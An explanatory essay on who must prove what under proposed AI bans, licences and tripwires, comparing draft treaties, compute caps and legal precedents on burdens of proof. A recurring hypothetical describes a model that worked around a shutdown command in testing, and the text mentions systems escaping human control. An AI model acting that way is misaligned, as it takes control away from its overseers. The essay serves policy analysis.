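# Who must prove what in layered AI prohibition regimes: bans, licences and tripwires

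## Burdens of proof and the three tiers

A layered AI prohibition regime combines a ban, licensed exceptions and tripwires for advanced AI. The ban covers superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, or the very large training runs that might produce it. Developers need a licence to build models that fall below the ban. A tripwire is a stated capability, behaviour or level of risk that halts already permitted work once someone shows that it is present.

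So far these regimes exist only as proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for them, that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue human ends and the first failure could be irreparable. They also want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, so their ban includes permissions.

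Each of the three tiers puts the burden of proof on a different party. Suppose a company wants to let a new model work unattended on customers' computers. In several thousand test runs, the model twice worked around a shutdown command that got in the way of its task. Some testers blame a faulty test set-up, others see a warning, and nobody has the tools to determine who is right. Whether the company may go ahead then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

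The same model and the same evidence lead to different outcomes under different rules. If the law bans such models until someone shows that they are safe, the company may not go ahead, because two unexplained cases are enough to prevent it from showing that. If the law allows such models until a regulator shows that they are dangerous, the company may go ahead, because two unexplained cases don't prove danger either. Under a licence, the outcome depends on the conditions. If the company only has to run the required shutdown tests, report the results and keep a technician on call, it can easily prove that it has done so and get its licence, even though nobody knows whether the model is safe. If it has to prove that the model reliably obeys shutdown commands, it won't get one.

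### The legal terms

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the matter stays in doubt. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider the question at all. *Persuasion and Production* (2011), a section of an American text on administrative law, draws the same distinction. For example, a customer wants a refund for a cracked kettle, but the shop suspects that he dropped it. He meets the burden of production by bringing in the kettle. If he also carries the burden of persuasion and nobody can tell who cracked it, he gets no refund.

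In the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), an administrative judge reached opposite results on near-even evidence after the burden of persuasion moved from one side to the other. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, thought the public schools' plan for him was inadequate, so they moved him to a private school and asked the school district to pay. After a three-day hearing, the judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district carried the burden. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party asking for relief, in this case the parents.

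The justices also remarked that "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise", which would make the burden of persuasion a minor matter. That is probably true of school hearings but much less likely to be true of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues point out that no one can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained, which is often when a licensing authority has to decide.

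The outcome also depends on the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, while criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts seldom put numbers on these standards, but numbers make their effect easier to see. Suppose officials have heard all the evidence about the company's model and think it 80 per cent likely to be safe. A company that must show safety to a standard of 99 per cent loses. A regulator who must show that danger is more likely than not also loses, because the officials think danger only 20 per cent likely. Whenever officials put the probability of safety between 50 and 99 per cent, the outcome depends on which rule applies, even if the evidence clearly favours one side.

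The default is what happens if nobody proves anything or the deciding body cannot agree. In the kettle dispute, the shop keeps the money until someone orders it to pay. The American special-education law behind the Schaffer case has a "stay-put" provision that keeps a child in the current placement during the dispute. In the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a change fails if the governing council cannot reach consensus on it. Deadlock therefore favours whoever likes the existing rule, whether that rule is a ban or a permission.

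A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the law draws from one fact unless the affected party disproves it. For example, a shop might treat any crack a customer reports within a day of delivery as the courier's fault unless the courier shows otherwise. In AI rules, the fact is often training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the conclusion is that the model is dangerous.

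Drafters need to settle what the affected party must do to rebut a presumption. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*), which governs American federal civil trials, that party must produce evidence against the presumption, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. Under a rival theory among evidence scholars, both burdens would shift. Rule 301 applies unless a federal statute provides otherwise, so a federal AI statute could adopt either version. A presumption that the affected party cannot rebut is in effect a flat rule. Under a compute cap with no exceptions, for example, a developer who exceeds the cap gains nothing by proving that the model is harmless.

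### What each tier asks, and of whom

In the ban tier, the activity is unlawful, and anyone who wants the ban loosened must show that the activity is safe, usually to a high standard. If they fail, or if the deciding body splits, the ban stays. Enforcing the ban carries a separate burden. An inspector who accuses a company of an illegal training run would ordinarily have to show that the run took place and exceeded the limit, unless the law includes a presumption in the inspector's favour.

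In the licence tier, the activity is unlawful without permission, and the applicant must show compliance with the conditions. Doubt also counts against the applicant here. But as the shutdown example showed, the applicant may have to prove something much narrower than safety. Procedural conditions (tests run, reports filed, plans approved) are far easier to prove than conditions on results, and a drafter who mixes the two may believe that a licence certifies more than it does.

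In the tripwire tier, licensed work continues unless the regulator shows that the danger has appeared, so it also continues when the signs are ambiguous. Drafters can soften this rule considerably by choosing a low standard of proof, or by letting the regulator stop work on early signs and requiring the developer, before work resumes, to show that the danger has not appeared.

A single project can fall under each of these rules in turn. The developer must prove compliance before starting a training run. During the run, the regulator watches for the tripwire and must justify a halt. If the developer later wants to train above the cap, the burden returns to those who want the larger run. Most designs also leave a free zone at the bottom, where nobody has to prove anything unless the authorities change the rules.

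### Two written designs

The fuller of the two designs is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. MIRI published it in November 2025 as a treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would run the system day to day. The draft sorts training runs by size, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the count of arithmetic steps that a run takes:

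- Above 10^24 FLOP, the parties ban training.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body may pause the run if monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and face no monitoring.

A further limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to additional training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Many of those models are above the main cap. Governments can't stop people from using the ones that developers have released openly, but they can still try to stop large modifications.

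The lower threshold is small by industry standards. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in roughly two years. Some models already in public use when Scher and colleagues wrote exceeded the 10^24 cap. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. They chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models. They call their numbers guesses that need further study, and the draft includes a procedure for changing them.

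*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) instead starts from the kind of system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the essay in March 2025. He worries most about systems that combine autonomy (acting over many steps without much human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks, including ones outside their training) and intelligence (matching human experts at what they do best). The essay's technical supplement, *Appendixes*, sorts systems into five risk tiers by these traits. From the second tier up, a developer may need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

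| Tier | What puts a model there | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one trait | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two traits | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits |
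| RT-3 | Strong in all three traits | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the same bound, plus set specifications such as a killswitch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP per second of inference | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

The second number in the RT-4 row caps the speed of inference, meaning running a finished model, at 10^20 FLOP per second. That is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips, using the MIRI draft's figure for the H100. The MIRI draft sets no comparable speed limit on running existing models.

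The word "also" in the RT-4 row is ambiguous, which would cause problems for anyone who copies the table into law. It could mean that only models strong in all three traits fall under the cap, or that any model above the numerical thresholds does. Aguirre's example of how a government might begin supports the wider reading, since it would stop every new run above 10^27 FLOP regardless of the model's traits.

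The table also has no explicit tripwires. The nearest equivalent is a proposal for legislation that specifies when a court may order a developer to stop high-risk work. Under the ordinary American rule from the Schaffer case, the party asking for such an order would carry the burden of persuasion.

The two designs treat particular models very differently. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. A new run of that size would be at least ten times MIRI's cap. In Aguirre's scheme, GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1, where the tier table sets no conditions on training, though his example of a first American step would have the developer register any run above 10^25 FLOP. Newer general models that match experts and carry out long tasks alone would fall in RT-3, where the developer needs a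 plan approved before training starts. The developer could still get permission for runs up to a cap a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

An earlier design, the treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), had two thresholds. From 10^21 FLOP upward, developers "must show" that they follow appropriate safeguards, and above 10^24 FLOP there is a moratorium.

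### How far any of this is law

As of mid-November 2026, no ban on superintelligence or cap on training compute appears to be in force in any country or under any treaty. The United States once came close to the lowest level of such a regime. Keep the Future Human notes that a 2023 executive order required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since rescinded it. Such registration requires a developer to disclose a run but leaves the developer free to continue it.

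The drafters don't expect quick adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and Aguirre called political and social will the key missing ingredient. MIRI sketches a gradual route. The United States and China would first renounce certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate verifiable limits on training.

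Actual diplomacy has reached, at most, the beginning of this route. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to a White House statement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

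US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans he described include no ban, cap or licence, and President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The alert channel may not be working yet. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted on 13 November, a few days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, that Bessent did not say whether it was operational.

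## Choosing who carries the burden and how heavy it is

A drafter can decide how convincing the proof must be by considering which mistake would be worse, and who should have to produce the evidence by considering who holds it. To decide what should happen before anyone has proved anything, the drafter can consider who is able to act on the evidence before harm occurs.

### Which mistake costs more

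An official deciding whether to allow an activity can mistakenly stop a safe one, causing a loss C1, or allow a dangerous one, causing a loss C2. For an AI model that advises patients, C1 includes the harm to patients who go without good advice and the developer's lost income, while C2 includes the injuries that bad advice causes.

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the activity is dangerous. Stopping it is a mistake only if it is safe, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from stopping is (1 − p) × C1. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected loss from allowing is p × C2. The official does better to stop whenever

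p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives p × (C1 + C2) > C1, so she should stop whenever

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters.

| C2 : C1 | Stop if the probability of danger exceeds | Allow only if the probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 9 : 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 50% |

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the rule matches the civil standard of "more likely than not". Criminal courts require stronger proof because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In the earlier example, officials who thought a model 80 per cent likely to be safe would stop it at the first two ratios and allow it at the third.

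Setting the threshold does not settle who should carry the burden. If officials can estimate the probability of danger, a rule that makes the developer show a 99 per cent probability of safety gives the same result as one that lets the regulator stop work on a 1 per cent probability of danger. Who carries the burden matters when officials can't make that estimate, and it also determines who has to collect evidence.

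A bill that puts the burden of proof on developers can look stricter than it is. Suppose one bill makes developers prove that their models are more likely than not to be safe, and another makes the regulator prove at least a 10 per cent chance of danger. A model with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous would pass under the first bill but fail under the second.

### What the formula leaves out

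People who disagree about AI rules often disagree about the losses. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because human extinction is among the possible outcomes. They quote a critic, John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with a danger on which there is no consensus. Two officials could agree that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and still decide differently, because one puts the ratio of losses at 99:1 and the other at 9:1. If a statute only tells officials to require "adequate" proof, each official will use her own ratio. The legislature would do better to settle the ratio, at least roughly, and write the standard of proof to match.

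Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't settle the ratio either, because the threshold then falls to zero and the official must stop anything that could conceivably lead to extinction. If stopping could also lead to extinction, for instance because a more reckless developer would take over the work, the same reasoning would forbid her to stop it.

The probabilities are no easier to agree on. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is an opinion about AI in general, but a licensing official needs a probability for a particular model. To apply a 1 per cent threshold, she must distinguish a 0.5 per cent danger from a 2 per cent one, and no existing test can do that for an unfamiliar kind of failure. She also can't use the failure rate in tests as the probability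 of danger. The model in the earlier example worked around a shutdown command in fewer than one in a thousand runs, but the probability that it is dangerous depends on why it did so and whether it would behave the same way outside the test.

A threshold for single decisions also does not account for how risks add up. Suppose a regulator allows 50 models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent. A public that would accept a 1 per cent risk might well reject a 40 per cent risk, so a drafter needs to decide whether the threshold applies to each model or to everything the regulator allows over some period.

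Irreversible harm complicates both sides of the formula. Nobody can reverse an extinction, but an official can usually lift a halt, so stopping something safe often causes only a delay. Suppose that allowing a dangerous system would do 99 units of harm, permanently refusing a safe one would do 11, and pausing a safe one for a month would do 1. The threshold is then 11/110, or 10 per cent, for a permanent refusal and 1/100, or 1 per cent, for the pause. A regulator can therefore consistently pause work when the evidence of danger is weak and require stronger evidence before ending it.

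This only holds if the pause achieves something. If the regulator learns nothing during the month and then lets the same system go ahead, the pause has only postponed the 99-unit loss. Some halts also do lasting damage, for example if a small company runs out of money or patients die waiting for a treatment.

Waiting for better evidence is dangerous when the evidence would be the harm itself. Druzin and colleagues quote Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when he argued in 1991 for acting on climate change before scientists were sure.

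### Who holds the evidence

The argument from access is that whoever has the evidence should have to produce it. A developer has the model, the training records and the internal test results, and can run new tests at any time. A regulator sees only what the developer hands over or what the law allows inspectors to collect. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is logical to transfer the burden of proof to AI developers, and that governments should not allow a product onto the market until its possible harms are fully understood.

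They rely on a 1995 dissent by Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. In 1974 the Court had ended New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific because France had committed to stop testing in the atmosphere. New Zealand came back in 1995, when France was testing underground, and argued that radioactive material could leak from the atolls. The Court did not let the case go forward, but Weeramantry thought it should have, partly because France held nearly all the relevant information. According to New Zealand, France had allowed only three limited investigations on one of the two atolls and none on the other, where the larger explosions took place.

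Weeramantry wrote that the law needs a way to deal with this difficulty, and that one way is to make whoever threatens the environment prove that the activity is safe. He considered this rule well enough established for the Court to use, but he didn't rely on it to reach his own conclusion. He put the burden on New Zealand and found that it had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to succeed if unanswered. His opinion is a weak precedent for reversing the burden because it is a dissent and its conclusion didn't depend on the reversal.

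The dissent's practical point is more useful to a drafter. Weeramantry noted that France could carry out an environmental impact assessment, and that if it confirmed the tests were safe, New Zealand's claim would fail. France could have produced the decisive evidence fairly easily, while New Zealand could hardly have produced it at all. Much AI evidence is like this, since an outsider might need months to work out what a developer could learn from its own logs in an afternoon.

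The rule also affects how hard a developer looks for problems. If the regulator has to prove danger and the developer has no duty to test, the developer is better off not running a test that might turn out badly. If the developer instead loses when the evidence is inconclusive, missing tests count against it.

The argument from access weakens where nobody has the evidence, because a developer cannot hand over knowledge it doesn't have. Druzin and colleagues write that developers "should fully understand" the threat from their products before selling them, but they also quote an open letter's warning that not even the creators of powerful AI systems can understand or reliably predict them. Access is therefore a strong reason to give developers the burden of producing logs, test results and incident reports, but a much weaker reason to give them the burden of persuasion when everyone has seen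 the same inconclusive evidence. The case for that has to rest on how much harm each of the two mistakes would do.

### What courts do when the text is unclear

A court may not read a reversed burden of proof into a general commitment to caution. The International Court of Justice declined to do so in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina claimed that Uruguay had broken a 1975 treaty on the river's use. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill it had built would not cause significant damage. Failing that, Argentina argued, both countries carried an equal burden. Uruguay replied that the treaty would need an explicit provision to reverse the burden.

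The Court held that whichever side asserts a fact must prove it. A precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but it did not reverse the burden of proof, and nothing in the treaty split the burden equally. The Court added that the respondent should still co-operate by providing evidence in its possession. It thus accepted a mild form of the argument from access without shifting the burden of persuasion.

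Argentina lost on pollution because it had not proved its case. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the Court's finding that there was "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. With the burden reversed, gaps in the record would have counted against Uruguay. But that might not have changed the result, as Uruguay maintained that it had submitted enough independent evidence to win either way.

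Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal they favour does not yet have enough international support, but they point to texts that state it outright. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, for example, required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not endanger health or marine life. An AI treaty meant to reverse the burden should be as explicit.

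Courts have been more willing to let governments act on incomplete evidence than to make defendants prove safety. Druzin and colleagues describe a 2001 asbestos dispute in which the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a country may in good faith base health measures on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. A government could use that ruling to defend an AI restriction against a trade complaint, but it would be much less helpful for forcing another state to restrict AI.

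An Australian court went further in *Telstra v Hornsby* (2006). The phone company wanted to build a mobile base station in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb (Bateman and Cashmere 2006, *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*). Residents and the local council feared that its electromagnetic emissions would harm their health. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, used the case to explain when the precautionary principle applies and what follows when it does.

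According to slides on the NSW Land and Environment Court's website, the evidentiary burden shifts only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that threat. The decision-maker must then assume that the threat is real, and the proponent must show that it doesn't exist or is negligible. If the threat is fairly certain, the authorities still have to act, but under ordinary rules for preventing known harms.

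Telstra never had to carry this burden. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the emissions met the applicable standard and nobody had shown a serious threat, so the principle did not apply. Without the two conditions, anyone who could describe a frightening possibility could have made Telstra prove it unfounded.

AI rules could copy this structure by requiring the regulator to present some objective evidence of a serious threat before the developer has to answer it. But Schuijers (2023) argues in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change* that the burden shifts only if there is scientific uncertainty, and the proponent must then prove that the risk is absent or negligible, which it can rarely do while the uncertainty lasts. She suggests that the principle instead lowers the standard of proof for the party asserting the harm. A reviewer can then ask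 whether the authorities applied the principle and were suitably cautious.

Her objection matters even more for AI, because uncertainty about how a new model will behave may last for years. In the shutdown example, two unexplained cases might well be enough to shift the burden, and the company would then have to rule out a danger that nobody knows how to rule out. A clause meant only to shift the burden would therefore ban any model that shows a warning sign. A drafter who wants something milder needs to specify a showing that a developer can make, such as finding the cause of the incidents, repairing the fault and passing new tests under independent supervision.

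### Who can act in time

Evidence is of little use if it arrives after the harm. Argentina went to court in May 2006 and got its judgment in April 2010. The pulp mill was running by then, so the judges could look at measurements of its actual discharges, which did not appear to have exceeded the limits. Waiting for such measurements is tolerable with a pulp mill, because a court can order a polluter to stop and a river may recover. For a system that might escape human control, the equivalent measurements could come too late.

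While Argentina and Uruguay were negotiating, Uruguay was not allowed to build. The Court held that Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk once the negotiations had failed, because the treaty did not ban building while the judges considered the case. The treaty also allowed a project to proceed if the other country didn't respond within 180 days of notice. So for four years the burden of proof in court had little practical effect, and whether Uruguay could build depended mostly on the default rule.

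Uruguay had started too early, and the Court found that it had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. But the Court considered it inappropriate to order the mill's removal for purely procedural breaches and treated its finding of wrongdoing as a sufficient remedy. An AI developer who expected the same outcome might start work without waiting for a decision. A rule that forbids work before a decision therefore needs a penalty large enough to deter an early start.

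If an activity could cause harm before a regulator could build a case against it, it should stay forbidden until someone justifies it. Large training runs plausibly meet this test. If the harm would develop slowly and an official could still reverse it, the activity can begin and the regulator can step in later. Many narrow uses of AI fall into this second category, such as a program that sorts a warehouse's orders.

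If the law forbids work until the authority approves it, an understaffed authority can also block every applicant simply by being slow. A deadline helps, but the drafter then has to decide what happens when the authority misses it. If silence counts as approval, as in the river treaty, a dangerous project can go ahead because the authority was busy, but if silence counts as refusal, delay still blocks applicants. One option is to treat silence as approval for small projects and as refusal for large ones, with a right to go to court and demand an answer.

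Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so a developer can't prove much about a particular model in advance. A rule that demands such proof before training is in practice a ban, which may be what the drafter wants for the largest runs. For smaller runs, it makes more sense to ask for a plan and safeguards beforehand, and for evidence about the model's behaviour as the run proceeds.

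### The dispute over precaution

People have long debated these choices in arguments over the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. That wording does not change who bears the burden of proof. A stronger version makes the people who want to do something risky prove that it is safe.

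The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Stopping an activity also carries risks, so a principle that forbids whatever might cause harm ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between," a line that Druzin and colleagues quote. If a government blocks an AI system that would speed up drug discovery, some patients will die of diseases those drugs would have treated. Applied consistently, the strong principle would forbid both the system and the decision to block it.

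Sunstein's point is a good reason to insist on including C1. The error-cost rule avoids the paralysis because it compares both losses and always produces an answer. But a drafter who considers only catastrophe when setting the standard has in effect treated C1 as zero, and is open to Sunstein's criticism.

Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases he thinks a large margin of safety makes sense and regulators need less evidence that the harm is likely. On this reading, critics of AI regulation who cite him against all precaution overlook part of his view. However, he also wants regulators to choose the least costly means to achieve their ends, so his principle supports a ban only if no less costly measure would keep the danger low enough. It gives less guidance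 if stopping development might itself lead to catastrophe, for instance by leaving the field to a hostile government.

Noah Sachs, another American legal scholar, defends the strong version as a rebuttable default, under which an activity is prohibited until its proponent meets the burden of proof. Because the prohibition can be lifted, it need not cause the paralysis that Sunstein describes, and it gives the proponent a reason to do the research. This answer is convincing where the proponent can realistically meet the burden. It is weaker for superintelligence, because nobody currently knows how to demonstrate that such a system would be safe, so the default would work as a ban. Supporters of a ban may be content with that, but they should defend it as a ban and admit that the way out is, for now, theoretical.

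The argument has resumed in AI policy under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Some opponents of regulation want governments to wait for better evidence. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". McGinnis would postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. Researchers also use the phrase "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and 17 others titled a 2025 article in *Science* "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites that article alongside the best-known critique of evidence-based AI policy.

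Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make that critique in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policymaking needs evidence but argue that demanding too much of it leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Their examples are tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation and protect industry.

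Under the error-cost rule, someone who wants 90 per cent proof of danger before a government may act is implying that stopping something safe is nine times worse than allowing something dangerous. Few people would defend that ratio for a possible catastrophe, although some might for a low-risk tool such as a spelling checker. The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real. A list of scares like the one over the Cheltenham phone mast would support the opposite conclusion.

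Their positive proposal is harder to reject. They want the first aim of AI regulation to be finding out about the risks, and set out 15 regulatory goals that would help governments do so. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do substantially more. A duty to run tests and report the results burdens a safe developer far less than a halt, so the error-cost rule justifies it at a much lower probability of danger, as long as the results could change what the regulator does. People who want strong evidence before any restriction have particular reason to support such duties, because developers hold most of that evidence.

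Reporting duties can't produce evidence that available tests can't find, so a regulator may receive a full report of incidents like those in the shutdown example and still have to decide without an explanation for them.

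## Sorting an activity into a tier and proving a breach

An official can't apply any of these burdens until she knows which tier a project belongs to. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, nobody has to prove anything about a training run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer who plans a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP must get inspectors to approve it. At 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP the agreement bans the run, however safe the model. A developer near a boundary may therefore gain more by disputing the FLOP count than by arguing that the model is safe.

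One side must also bear the burden of proving the count, and that side loses if the records are unclear. Scher and colleagues in practice put this burden on the developer before training starts, because either the American or the Chinese inspectors can withhold approval. Once a run has started, the burden normally falls on the accuser.

### Which computations count

The planned size of a single training run is the easiest fact to establish. According to recital 112 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross a threshold. They therefore have the evidence and can reasonably be expected to produce it.

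The total still depends on how the law counts operations. Scher and colleagues' draft uses either the number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. The number of bits determines how precisely a chip represents each number. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 8 × 10^23 operations reaches the 10^24 cap when a quarter of them use 32 bits and the rest use 16. The draft doesn't state a conversion rate, although it weights operations by bit length when measuring chip capacity.

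Larger differences come from the work around the main training run. Developers train trial models to choose settings, fine-tune finished models with further training, and distil large models by training smaller ones on their outputs. *Keep the Future Human* counts every computation that could have affected the final model, including the training of any other AI that supplied its data. Scher and colleagues count only processes that adjust a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The table applies both rules to three invented projects.

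| Project | Count under Keep the Future Human | Count under Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers train five trial models at 10^23 FLOP each, discard them, and train the final model at 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 if the trials and the final run form one large search for settings, otherwise 6 × 10^23 |
| A small model takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on text from a model that took 3 × 10^24 | 3.05 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 |
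| A company spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP fine-tuning an existing model that took 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23, which exceeds the separate limit of 10^23 for existing models |

With a cap of 10^24, the small distilled model in the second row would be illegal under the first rule but eligible for approval under the second. The reverse could be true of the first project. A drafter who combines a cap from one proposal with a counting rule from another may therefore ban projects that neither proposal meant to ban.

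EU regulators take another approach to fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than thirty times the limit that Scher and colleagues set. The EU rule determines who has to document and test a model, whereas Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making old models much stronger.

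Their definitions don't specify whether separate rounds of further training on one model count together toward the limit. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on an old model would each be legal, but would total nine times the limit. Inspectors would have to approve every round and could refuse, but they would have no rule to cite.

The counting rule in Keep the Future Human also sets a burden of proof. An earlier computation that could have influenced the model counts unless there is a clear reason to believe that it didn't. The chain of earlier computations ends only where a person has significantly changed the material. A developer who trains on web text would therefore have to show that any AI-written passages had no effect or that people had edited them enough, and hardly anyone keeps such records. If the text came from a competitor's model, the developer may not even know how much compute that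 model took. To address this, the regulator could publish a default compute figure for each widely used model, which developers could use unless they had better evidence.

By 2025, laws and bills in the EU, California, New York and Michigan had begun to tie duties to compute or development cost, but there was no standard method of counting either. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposed seven principles for such a method.

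Capability is much harder to prove than compute because nobody can reliably predict it before training. Scher and colleagues therefore settle for compute, but the tiers in Keep the Future Human depend on capability, even for duties that apply before training. A developer who expects a general, autonomous model to fall short of human experts only has to register the run. If the finished model matches experts, it belongs in the next tier up, and the developer has trained it without the required approval. The law should specify whether this is a breach. If a reasonable expectation is a defence, the developer should have to record its prediction and reasons before training starts.

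Testing a finished model doesn't settle its tier permanently. *Keep the Future Human* treats a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it perform long tasks, so an examiner has to try modifying it. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. A regulator therefore needs the power to reclassify a model after release, even if the developer classified it honestly.

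### A run just under the cap

Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the cap is 10^24, and the estimate could be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reports that EU guidelines accept estimates within that margin, whether the developer works from hardware records or from the model's design. The true total could then be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^23 to 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run may have exceeded the cap.

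If the developer must show that the run can't exceed the cap, it loses unless it cuts the declared figure to about 7.7 × 10^23, because 30 per cent more than that is 10^24. If it only has to show that the run will more likely than not stay below the cap, it wins easily, because the chance of exceeding the cap is about 8 per cent if every total in the range is equally likely.

Now suppose the run has finished and an inspector has to prove a breach, using a measurement with the same margin of error. To rule out a legal run, she needs a measurement above about 1.43 × 10^24, since 30 per cent less than that is 10^24. A measurement between 7.7 × 10^23 and 1.43 × 10^24 is consistent with both compliance and a breach, so if the rule requires near-certainty, whoever carries the burden of proof loses.

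The error-cost rule needs care here because a run that exceeds the cap is not necessarily dangerous. A run of 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP is hardly riskier than one of 0.99 × 10^24, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect danger. If officials treated the 8 per cent chance of exceeding the cap as the probability of danger, one who stops work above 10 per cent would allow the run, and one who stops it above 1 per cent would not. An official who also insists that the whole range of error lie below the cap adds a second safety margin to the one already built into it. The legislature may want that, but it could achieve the same result more openly with a lower cap.

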